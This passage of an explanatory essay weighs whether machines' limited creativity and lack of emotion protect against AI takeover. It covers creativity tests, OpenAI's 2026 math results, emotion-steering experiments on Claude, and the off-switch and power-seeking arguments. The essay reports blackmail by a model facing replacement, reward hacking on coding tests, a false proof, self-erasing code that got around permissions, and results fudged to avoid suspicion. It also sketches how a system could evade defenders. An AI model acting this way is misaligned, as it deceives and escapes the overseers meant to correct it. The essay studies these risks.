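Domanti and colleagues divided 81 psychology students into a more creative and a less creative group. ChatGPT-4o's ideas for unusual uses were more original than those of the less creative group but less original than those of the more creative group. The same pattern appears in most of the better studies. On short verbal tasks, the models of 2023 to mid-2025 were at least about as original as the average person, but less original than the best people. These results are enough to reject the claim that machines have no creativity, if creativity means what these tests measure.

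### The same ideas again and again

Scoring each list separately doesn't show how often a model repeats words across lists. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the lists that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues got from GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4. GPT-4 itself used "microscope" in 70% of its lists. Among people, the most common word was "car", at 1.4%. A list with "ocean" and "microscope" may score very well, but the next hundred lists from the same model will add little that is new. Raising the temperature reduced the repetition.

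Stories have the same problem. A single story by a model may look creative, but *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes models' stories as highly alike when taken together, because models tend to recombine elements that are frequent in their training data. A thousand copies of a model would therefore be a poor substitute for a thousand people if the task needed varied ideas. Huang and colleagues trace the sameness to training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely next word, which is rarely the most original one. Using AI can also make people's ideas more alike. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI had more creative ideas individually, but the group's ideas became less varied.

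### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows a harder test of creativity than word lists do, because a proof of an open problem is new to everyone and is either valid or not.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, said he was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In Boden's terms, the model made a combination that specialists had missed for eighty years. Human mathematicians substantially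 improved on the result within weeks.

The originality of OpenAI's August results is harder to judge. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI's model generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts. But Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. A model trained on a large share of published mathematics can restate somebody else's idea, and a reader who doesn't know the original may think the idea is new.

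OpenAI published a far larger set on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate its cost at $100 to $1,000.

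These results needed much less computing than OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which it announced on 8 September. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that the Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents running for some 88 hours. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October result came from one agent given one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised people to treat that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

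The proofs are easier to check than the way the model found them. For about 42% of the main results, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Human readers have to check the rest, and they have already found mistakes. Within a day of release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

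Even when a proof passes in Lean, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for this release. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University had just found that the Lean proof in the Navier–Stokes work does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, though, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the formal statements in the October release are faithful, around 156 results will stand even if all the others fail.

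Mathematicians have disagreed about the quality of the papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) includes several of their opinions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the day of the release began a new era for mathematics. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, called the release a turning point in the history of mathematics, but found the papers badly written and sometimes wrong, despite some outstanding ideas (news.at's *Mathematik und KI*).

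OpenAI made further claims on 26 October, including a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. It withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders cannot yet judge that claim.

These results contradict Lovelace's claim, even on a cautious count. Nobody at OpenAI knew the proofs, so nobody could have ordered the model to produce them step by step. The results are much weaker evidence of transformation, because a proof usually answers a question someone else has asked, within rules that everyone accepts. Calegari thinks that choosing worthwhile problems may become more important than proving things. Models may do some of this too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that a few of the questions were so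 specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

### The artist and the escape artist

People who dismiss a takeover because they think machines lack creativity also assume that a takeover would need it, which is harder to defend than the claim about machines. Creativity can mean an artist's ability to make something new that other people find moving, beautiful or funny. It can also mean the ability to find an unforeseen way to reach a goal, as when a prisoner opens a lock with a piece of a spoon.

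Original writing and resourceful problem-solving don't always go together. Lu and colleagues treated creative writing and unconventional problem-solving as separate fields, and took their problems from a collection in which the solver has to use everyday objects for unintended purposes. They then tested an automatic measure of originality that checks how much of a text already exists on the web. Stories by people scored an average of 0.72 and stories by models 0.53, but unconventional solutions scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75. The measure, which tracks fresh wording, barely distinguished resourceful solutions from ordinary ones. For the same reason, we can infer little from a model's poor jokes about what it might do when it meets an obstacle.

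Huang and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They argue that nothing a language model produces is creative in the psychological sense, because the model has no intentions, does not consciously evaluate its ideas, and has no body or experience of the world. They add that this objection concerns the process behind the output and is compatible with the output scoring highly. The risk of a takeover depends on the output rather than the process, since a program that gets past a security system causes the owners the same problem whether or not it was creative in that sense.

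A takeover of daily life would need very little artistic creativity. Most paid work and nearly all housework consists of things that people already know how to do, such as driving a truck, answering a complaint or folding towels. Some ordinary work does require improvising, as when a plumber finds a pipe in the wrong place. This is part of what the economist David Autor meant when he listed creativity among the obstacles to replacing workers. But improvising of this kind mostly means combining familiar methods, which is the kind of creativity for which the evidence in machines is best. Even in the arts, businesses often buy work of average quality. Machines could take over much commercial illustration and background music without matching the best people, though much of it would probably look and sound alike.

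Loss of control can begin without any creativity in the machine. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and slowed thousands of machines, and he soon could not stop it. The program used only a short list of methods that Morris had written into it, including known weaknesses in common software. People regained control within days, largely because the program could not switch to new methods once administrators had understood the existing ones and repaired the weaknesses.

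### Whether limits on originality still protect people

The Morris case suggests the best argument that creativity matters. A system might escape control for a day using only known tricks, but to stay out of control it would have to keep finding new methods, because people would learn and change their defences. If its copies all tended towards the same few ideas, as GPT-4-turbo did with "ocean", defenders who had worked out one copy's approach could predict what the others would do.

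Mathematics may also make machines look more creative than they are. A model can fail at thousands of proofs without doing any harm, and it can use Lean to check whether one succeeds. A system trying to evade people has no such checker, and a failed attempt may expose it. Some evidence suggests that models are mediocre judges of ideas when they have no checker. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models rate 1,103 ideas from people, and the correlation with trained human raters was only 0.50. On this view, a system with present limits might cause serious incidents, but people would win a long contest.

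This argument gives a good reason to expect the first losses of control to be small, but it depends on several conditions that may not hold. One is that defenders notice the failed attempts. A system could make many of them unseen by practising on a private copy of the software it was trying to break. A success rate of 6% could then be enough, since the system needs only one method that works. In some security tasks, it could also easily check whether an attempt had worked, because it would only need to see whether its program had got into the computer.

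A takeover also wouldn't require a system to be more original than the best people. Criminals defraud banks every day with methods that are decades old. A model's training data covers most of those methods, and training sometimes produces solutions that its engineers did not foresee. If a system needed an idea it couldn't produce, it might find one in print or pay somebody for one.

The argument also gets weaker with time. Nearly all the creativity tests used models released by mid-2025, and even the newest of those were more than a year old when OpenAI published its proofs in October 2026. OpenAI went from one notable counterexample in May 2026 to hundreds of claimed results in October, and the October results took far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. The sameness of models' output may be harder to fix because it comes from the way they learn, but engineers can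 already reduce it by changing the sampling temperature. Someone who relies on machines' lack of originality for safety until the end of 2031 is assuming that this progress will stop soon or that it will not carry over from mathematics to practical problems, which is possible but which nobody has yet shown.

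## Whether machines lack emotion, and whether a goal needs feeling behind it

People who say that machines have no emotions may be making either of two arguments. One is that nurses, therapists and teachers need empathy, so machines without it cannot take over their jobs. The other is that a machine without feelings has no ambition, resentment or fear of death, so it will never try to take control from people. Someone can accept one and reject the other, and the two arguments need different evidence. For instance, how patients rate a chatbot's sympathy has little bearing on whether the chatbot would resist being switched off.

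"Lacking emotion" is also ambiguous. A machine might be unable to recognise emotions from someone's words, face or circumstances. It might be unable to express them in words and gestures. Or it might recognise and express emotions well but never have them. People can also recognise and express emotions without feeling much, as when a tired doctor sees that a patient is frightened and speaks kindly to him. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) similarly divides empathy into understanding what another person thinks and feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to relieve the suffering.

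### Recognising what people feel

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The natural answer is relief. Other questions are about what to do. In one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting, and the possible responses range from listening to him at the risk of being late to offering to talk another day.

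Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores came from the designers' first trials of the tests, mostly on university students.

| What the test asks | Models' average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Which action would best help someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a person is feeling | 85% | 67% |
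| How to handle one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to handle other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%, and every model beat the human average on every test. Some of the lead could come from memorization, since the questions from three of the tests are online and may have been in the models' training data. But copyright restricts access to the questions about handling one's own emotions, and the models' 30-point lead on those was as large as on any test. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. A group of 467 people found them about as difficult overall as the originals, and raters judged that 88% of the new situations were not close copies of any original.

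A more important limitation is that experts or theories of emotion decide which answers are correct, so textbook knowledge raises scores. A person can know the best way to calm a quarrel and still shout. Schlegel and colleagues add that real conversations are messier than test questions, that the tests come from Western countries, and that small changes in wording can disrupt a model's performance. Still, models can evidently recognise emotions in short written descriptions better than most students can. The tests weren't designed to measure whether models have emotions themselves.

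### How people rate a machine's sympathy

Models also express sympathy well in writing. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which medical professionals compared doctors' and an AI's replies to questions on a Reddit forum, without knowing which was which. The professionals preferred the AI's reply in 78.6% of 585 cases and also rated its replies as more empathetic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside raters preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders.

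People tend to rate a reply lower when they believe a machine wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people, using AI-written replies labeled as either human or AI. People found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human. Even then, the more they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe another experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the difference disappeared when every reply was correctly labeled.

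Most of this research assigned people a reply, but Wenger and colleagues let them choose whether a person or an AI would answer, and always told them the truth about the source. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Participants chose a person between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated replies higher when they had chosen the AI. The gap was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduates had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 when the human replies had been selected for quality, including some by crisis responders. For events from participants' own lives, it was about 0.3.

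These ratings may be biased because participants rated only replies from the source they picked, and they may have picked the AI when they expected it to do well. The human authors were also strangers, and a reply from a close friend might have scored far higher.

The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the other person that they matter. Wenger and colleagues found that people did care about effort, but thought the AI had put in more than the human writers. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, points out that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about it, since a parent's empathy is still worth something when the child doubts it. By the same reasoning, a high rating in these experiments is evidence that an AI's reply comforted someone, but it doesn't settle whether it also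 matters that somebody cared.

The argument about work is therefore partly right but claims too much. Many people want a person to comfort them, and some will pay for one. But participants in these experiments chose the AI about four times in ten, even though a person was available at no extra cost. Outside an experiment, the alternative to AI may be an expensive appointment three weeks away, or nobody at all. However, the experiments tested single written replies, not a course of therapy, and much of a nurse's work is physical. So machines' lack of felt emotion will probably slow their entry into caring work and leave a good part of it to people, but not keep machines out altogether.

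### The argument from evolution

The best-known case that machines would have no motive to take over is Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). Zador is a neuroscientist, and LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The confusion is natural, because our clever primate ancestors could use their intelligence to gain rank and have more offspring. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which built in the instinct to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve that instinct, and their intelligence "can serve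 whatever goals we set for it".

LeCun and Zador supported this by comparing animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans also don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over females. The drive to dominate therefore seems more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly blamed the fear of a robot uprising partly on confusing intelligence with a "will to power".

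LeCun also argued that the debate was premature. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as saying that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for intelligent autonomous systems, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Progress in AI can weaken this argument, but it doesn't affect the one about evolution.

### A goal without a feeling

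The central claim, that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, is probably right. People who worry about losing control of AI can accept it, because their worry doesn't depend on such a drive.

A goal can direct behaviour without any feeling behind it, as it does in a chess program. In the classic design, the program lists the legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores the resulting positions, giving higher scores to those closer to a win, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. When an opponent attacks its queen, the program usually moves the queen to safety, because positions without a queen score badly. It feels no fear of losing the queen and no malice towards its opponent, but the opponent faces much the same problem as if it did, because the program still chooses every move to try to win.

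LeCun and Zador define intelligence by the pursuit of a goal, so they would presumably agree about the chess program. Their confidence depends on people setting the goals, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell doubt. A system without an evolved instinct could still have a goal that people hadn't intended, and that goal might still give it reasons to stay switched on.

The harm people have done to orangutans has had little to do with hostility. People have cleared large areas of the forests where orangutans live, often to plant oil palms. Hardly anyone did so from a desire to dominate orangutans. The growers wanted to sell palm oil, the forest was in the way, and the orangutans could not stop them.

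A machine could also acquire something that works like an instinct without going through natural selection itself. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text written by people, who did evolve. People write about being afraid, begging for their jobs and taking revenge, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn how frightened or vengeful people behave. Researchers can test whether this affects what the model does when it works as an assistant.

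### Emotion patterns in a language model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published it in April 2026. The paper, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, describes "functional emotions", which are internal patterns that influence a model's behaviour as emotions would. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

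As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the next word depends on them. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion, fed the stories back into the model, and recorded its activations. They then identified the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion's stories.

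The researchers next checked that the patterns weren't just a by-product of those stories. In a large collection of other documents, each pattern was most active in passages that clearly involved its emotion. The patterns also responded to danger when the emotional wording stayed the same. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

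None of this proves that the patterns affect behaviour. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. To find out whether the patterns were causes, the researchers used steering, which changes the activations directly while the model is running. If *h* is the list of activations at some point and *v* is the pattern for an emotion, steering replaces *h* with

*h* + *αv*

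where *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* strengthens the pattern and a negative one suppresses it. The prompt stays the same, so if the model then behaves differently, the change in activations must be responsible.

The researchers tested this on Claude's preferences among 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Without steering, Claude tended to prefer activities that activated patterns for pleasant emotions. When the researchers strengthened one of these patterns while Claude was reading about an activity, Claude preferred that activity more strongly.

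### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

In the best-known experiment, Claude played an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that another AI system was about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail him. The "desperate" pattern rose as the model wrote in its reasoning about how little time was left, peaked as the model decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

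An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of scenarios like this one. The rate rose when researchers strengthened "desperate" and fell when they strengthened "calm". Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate reached 72% when the researchers pushed the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse.

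Other patterns had less simple effects. A moderate increase in "anger" made blackmail more frequent, but with a large increase the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and Anthropic suggests this removed a kind of hesitation.

A second set of experiments used programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or testing measure without doing the task it stands for. The "desperate" pattern rose with each failure, spiked when the model's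 reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering again affected the model's behavior. It cheated more when steered toward "desperate" and less when steered toward "calm".

When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated more and its text included outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the text read as composed and methodical, so someone who checked only the writing for signs of agitation would have missed the change.

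These results have limits. The company, the emails and the affair were all invented, and Anthropic states that the released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail. The 72% figure came from deliberately altering the model's activations, so it isn't an estimate of how often any system would blackmail someone in normal use. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The experiments don't show that the model felt desperate, or felt anything, but they do show that a pattern it learned from human writing can push it towards harmful behaviour, including behaviour that would keep it running. This is a problem for the argument from evolution, because the model acted, in a story, somewhat as a person with a survival instinct might, without having evolved one.

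### What the patterns stand for

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that "emotion" is the right word for these patterns. They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, and they would say a threatened crowd has a collective emotion because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up. But they argue that emotions interpret a situation and then reorganise how the whole system responds to it, and that Claude's patterns at best do part of the interpreting. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas they argue that Claude's patterns only alter which words come out, like any other feature of the context. They also point out that brain scans haven't found one consistent signature for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" pattern looks more like knowledge of the concept than like being afraid.

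This is a good reason not to say that Claude was desperate. It matters less to the question of control, because Goldenberg and Gross accept that the patterns alter what the model does, and a victim of blackmail would be no better off if only a concept of desperation had caused it.

The objection in Peiris (2026), *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, has more practical consequences. Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, suggests that the patterns may track situations, such as running out of options or having a clear way forward, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a researcher looking for emotions will find patterns that overlap with those situations. On this view, the "desperate" pattern fades when the model finds a way to cheat because the model is no longer stuck.

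Peiris draws on Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. In one episode, as the model tried to prove something that could not be proved, the "desperate" pattern rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Patterns for hope and satisfaction then grew as it presented a false proof. In two other episodes the model hid what it had done. It once used code that erased itself after getting around a restriction on its permissions, and once widened a margin of error so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed these two episodes with other tools and didn't report the emotion patterns, which Peiris proposes measuring. If they stayed flat while the patterns for concealment were strongly active, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

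Peiris argues that if desperation were the real cause of the cheating, strengthening it should have made the model's writing look desperate. This point is weak, because desperate people can be outwardly calm. The rest of her argument is harder to dismiss, because steering shows that a pattern has an effect, but not what it represents. The experiments published so far fit both interpretations.

### Whether a lack of compassion makes machines less safe

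Emotions restrain people as well as motivate them, so a lack of emotional motives does not by itself make a machine safe. Someone with a chance to commit fraud may decide against it because they pity the victim, expect to feel guilty, or fear being caught. A machine without feelings would have none of these reasons to stop. It might still be good at recognising what people feel and saying the right thing, as current models already are, and those skills are useful for fraud and other kinds of persuasion.

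The experiments give this worry some support. Blackmail became more common when the researchers suppressed "nervous". In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Peiris describes, strengthening patterns for unpleasant emotions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while strengthening patterns for pleasant emotions had the opposite effect. So the patterns most like worry and hesitation sometimes restrained harmful behavior, but "desperate", which is also an unpleasant emotion, made blackmail and cheating more likely. Making a model more emotional in general would therefore be a poor safety measure.

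If goals can direct behaviour without feeling, limits on behaviour can too. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone's arm protects the arm without feeling compassion. In the Mythos tests, a pattern for the personality trait "perfectionist" had much the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia". But somebody has to build those limits and make sure they hold in unforeseen situations, whereas most people acquire some sympathy for others without anyone having to build it in. LeCun and Zador cite Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm. Asimov's robots obey it because their makers built it in, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a language model.

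If machines feel nothing, they will not seize power out of hatred, pride or fear of death, which is a fair answer to films in which they do. But a lack of feeling isn't enough to show that people will stay in control, which depends on what goals a system has, whether those goals give it reasons to resist correction, and how well its makers' restraints work.

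## Why a system pursuing a goal might resist being controlled

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined machines more intelligent than people and suggested that we might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how hard that would be. A system will usually do worse at its goal if someone switches it off, so a capable enough system may have a reason to stop people from doing so. That reason comes from the goal, not from a survival instinct, so LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution doesn't rule it out.

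### Where the argument came from

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made an early version of the argument in the journal *Science* in 1960, though it was based on machines' speed rather than on resistance. Machines act much faster than people, so a person may notice that a machine is doing the wrong thing only when it is too late to intervene. Wiener argued that people therefore need to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

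In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, because all of these would help it win more games.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this reasoning into two general claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out, this resembles David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. If Bostrom is right, a machine could understand that drying up the oceans would be a disaster and still do it, because understanding a problem doesn't give a system the goal of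 avoiding it. This is the usual reply to Dileep George's argument about the robot and the spill.

Bostrom's other claim is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else, as a person might want a driving licence to get to work. Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

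A system that tries to keep its goals unchanged would be harder to control, because people correct a system partly by changing its goals. A machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible will probably make fewer if its owners retrain it to pursue a different goal, so retraining is almost as bad for its current goal as being switched off.

Stuart Russell summed up the case for self-preservation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also described a hypothetical system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the medical trials.

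### Why the argument needs neither malice nor consciousness

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and its planning program picks the plan most likely to succeed. There is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, a plan that leaves the switch alone succeeds 90% of the time, and one that first disables it succeeds every time, so the program picks the plan that disables the switch. Like the chess program's choice of a move, this calculation involves no feeling, and it works the same way whether or not the robot is conscious.

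The argument in this example depends on several assumptions. The program has to represent the switch and the chance that someone will press it, and the robot needs some way to disable it. The benefits of tampering must also outweigh the risks. If tampering had a one-in-five chance of breaking the robot's arm, leaving the switch alone would be the better plan. The goal must also be only about coffee. A robot with the goal of delivering coffee unless somebody objects would have no reason to touch the switch, so the risk of resistance depends heavily on whether engineers can reliably give a system that kind of goal.

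### Turner's theorem

The coffee robot is one example, but Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model of decisions over time called a Markov decision process, in which the world is a list of possible states. At each step, an agent takes an action that moves it to another state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ at 0 considers only the next state.

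In this model, shutdown is usually a terminal state, meaning that no action leads out of it. Imagine a robot at a junction with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a corridor with four rooms, any of which the robot can stay in forever. We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw the reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. The robot is so patient that only where it ends up matters.

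The best policy is then to go to whichever of the five lasting states has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest draw, so shutdown is best in one case in five, and the best policy avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards independently. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards, say 1 to 5, to the five states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them, which is again one in five. Turner and colleagues' proof also swaps rewards between states. For every reward function that makes shutdown best, at least one swapped version makes something else best, and usually several do. In their theorem, "most reward functions" means most of these swapped versions.

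Whether a robot avoids shutdown depends partly on how far ahead it looks. A robot that considered only the next step would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the corridor. If both rewards were drawn from the same distribution, it would choose shutdown half the time, however many rooms lay beyond the corridor.

Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state *s* as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

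POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't control it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a very patient robot has a power of 0.5 in the shutdown state, which is the average of one draw. In the corridor it has 0.8, the average of the best of four, so "seeking power" can mean just stepping into a corridor with several doors.

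Turner and colleagues also built a small environment in which moving towards more power is best for only a third of reward functions, so the theorem isn't true merely by definition. But it covers many situations that involve shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, a patient player should therefore avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

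Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their model assumes an agent that sees the whole state of the world and always finds the best policy, which trained systems rarely do. Designers also usually try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal decisions. It also appears in a wide range of other decision procedures, as long as changing some setting can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that trained systems should tend to seek power insofar as they actually optimise the reward function they were trained on. Whether they do depends on training, and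 theorems of this kind can't settle it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues looked for a design that would give a machine a reason to keep its off switch. An earlier proposal was to adjust a machine's goal so that it had no preference about staying on. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. They instead proposed giving the machine the goal of doing what is good for a person, while leaving it uncertain about what that is.

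In the game, a machine considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine calculates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits, and the person knows the action's true value, the person allows it when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, compared with 2 for acting at once and 0 for the machine switching itself off. The machine leaves the switch working because the person's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

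The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain or the person less reliable. The table shows the average value of each choice, including waiting for a person who makes the wrong decision one time in ten for both good and bad actions.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Switching itself off | Waiting for a person who is always right | Waiting for a person who errs one time in ten |
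|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

At 60% confidence, the machine still does best by waiting, even with the less reliable person. At 95%, it does better by bypassing that person. A completely certain machine gains nothing by waiting even for someone who never errs, and loses by waiting for anyone who does. With these payoffs, a machine that leans towards acting will wait only if the person errs less often than the machine expects to be wrong.

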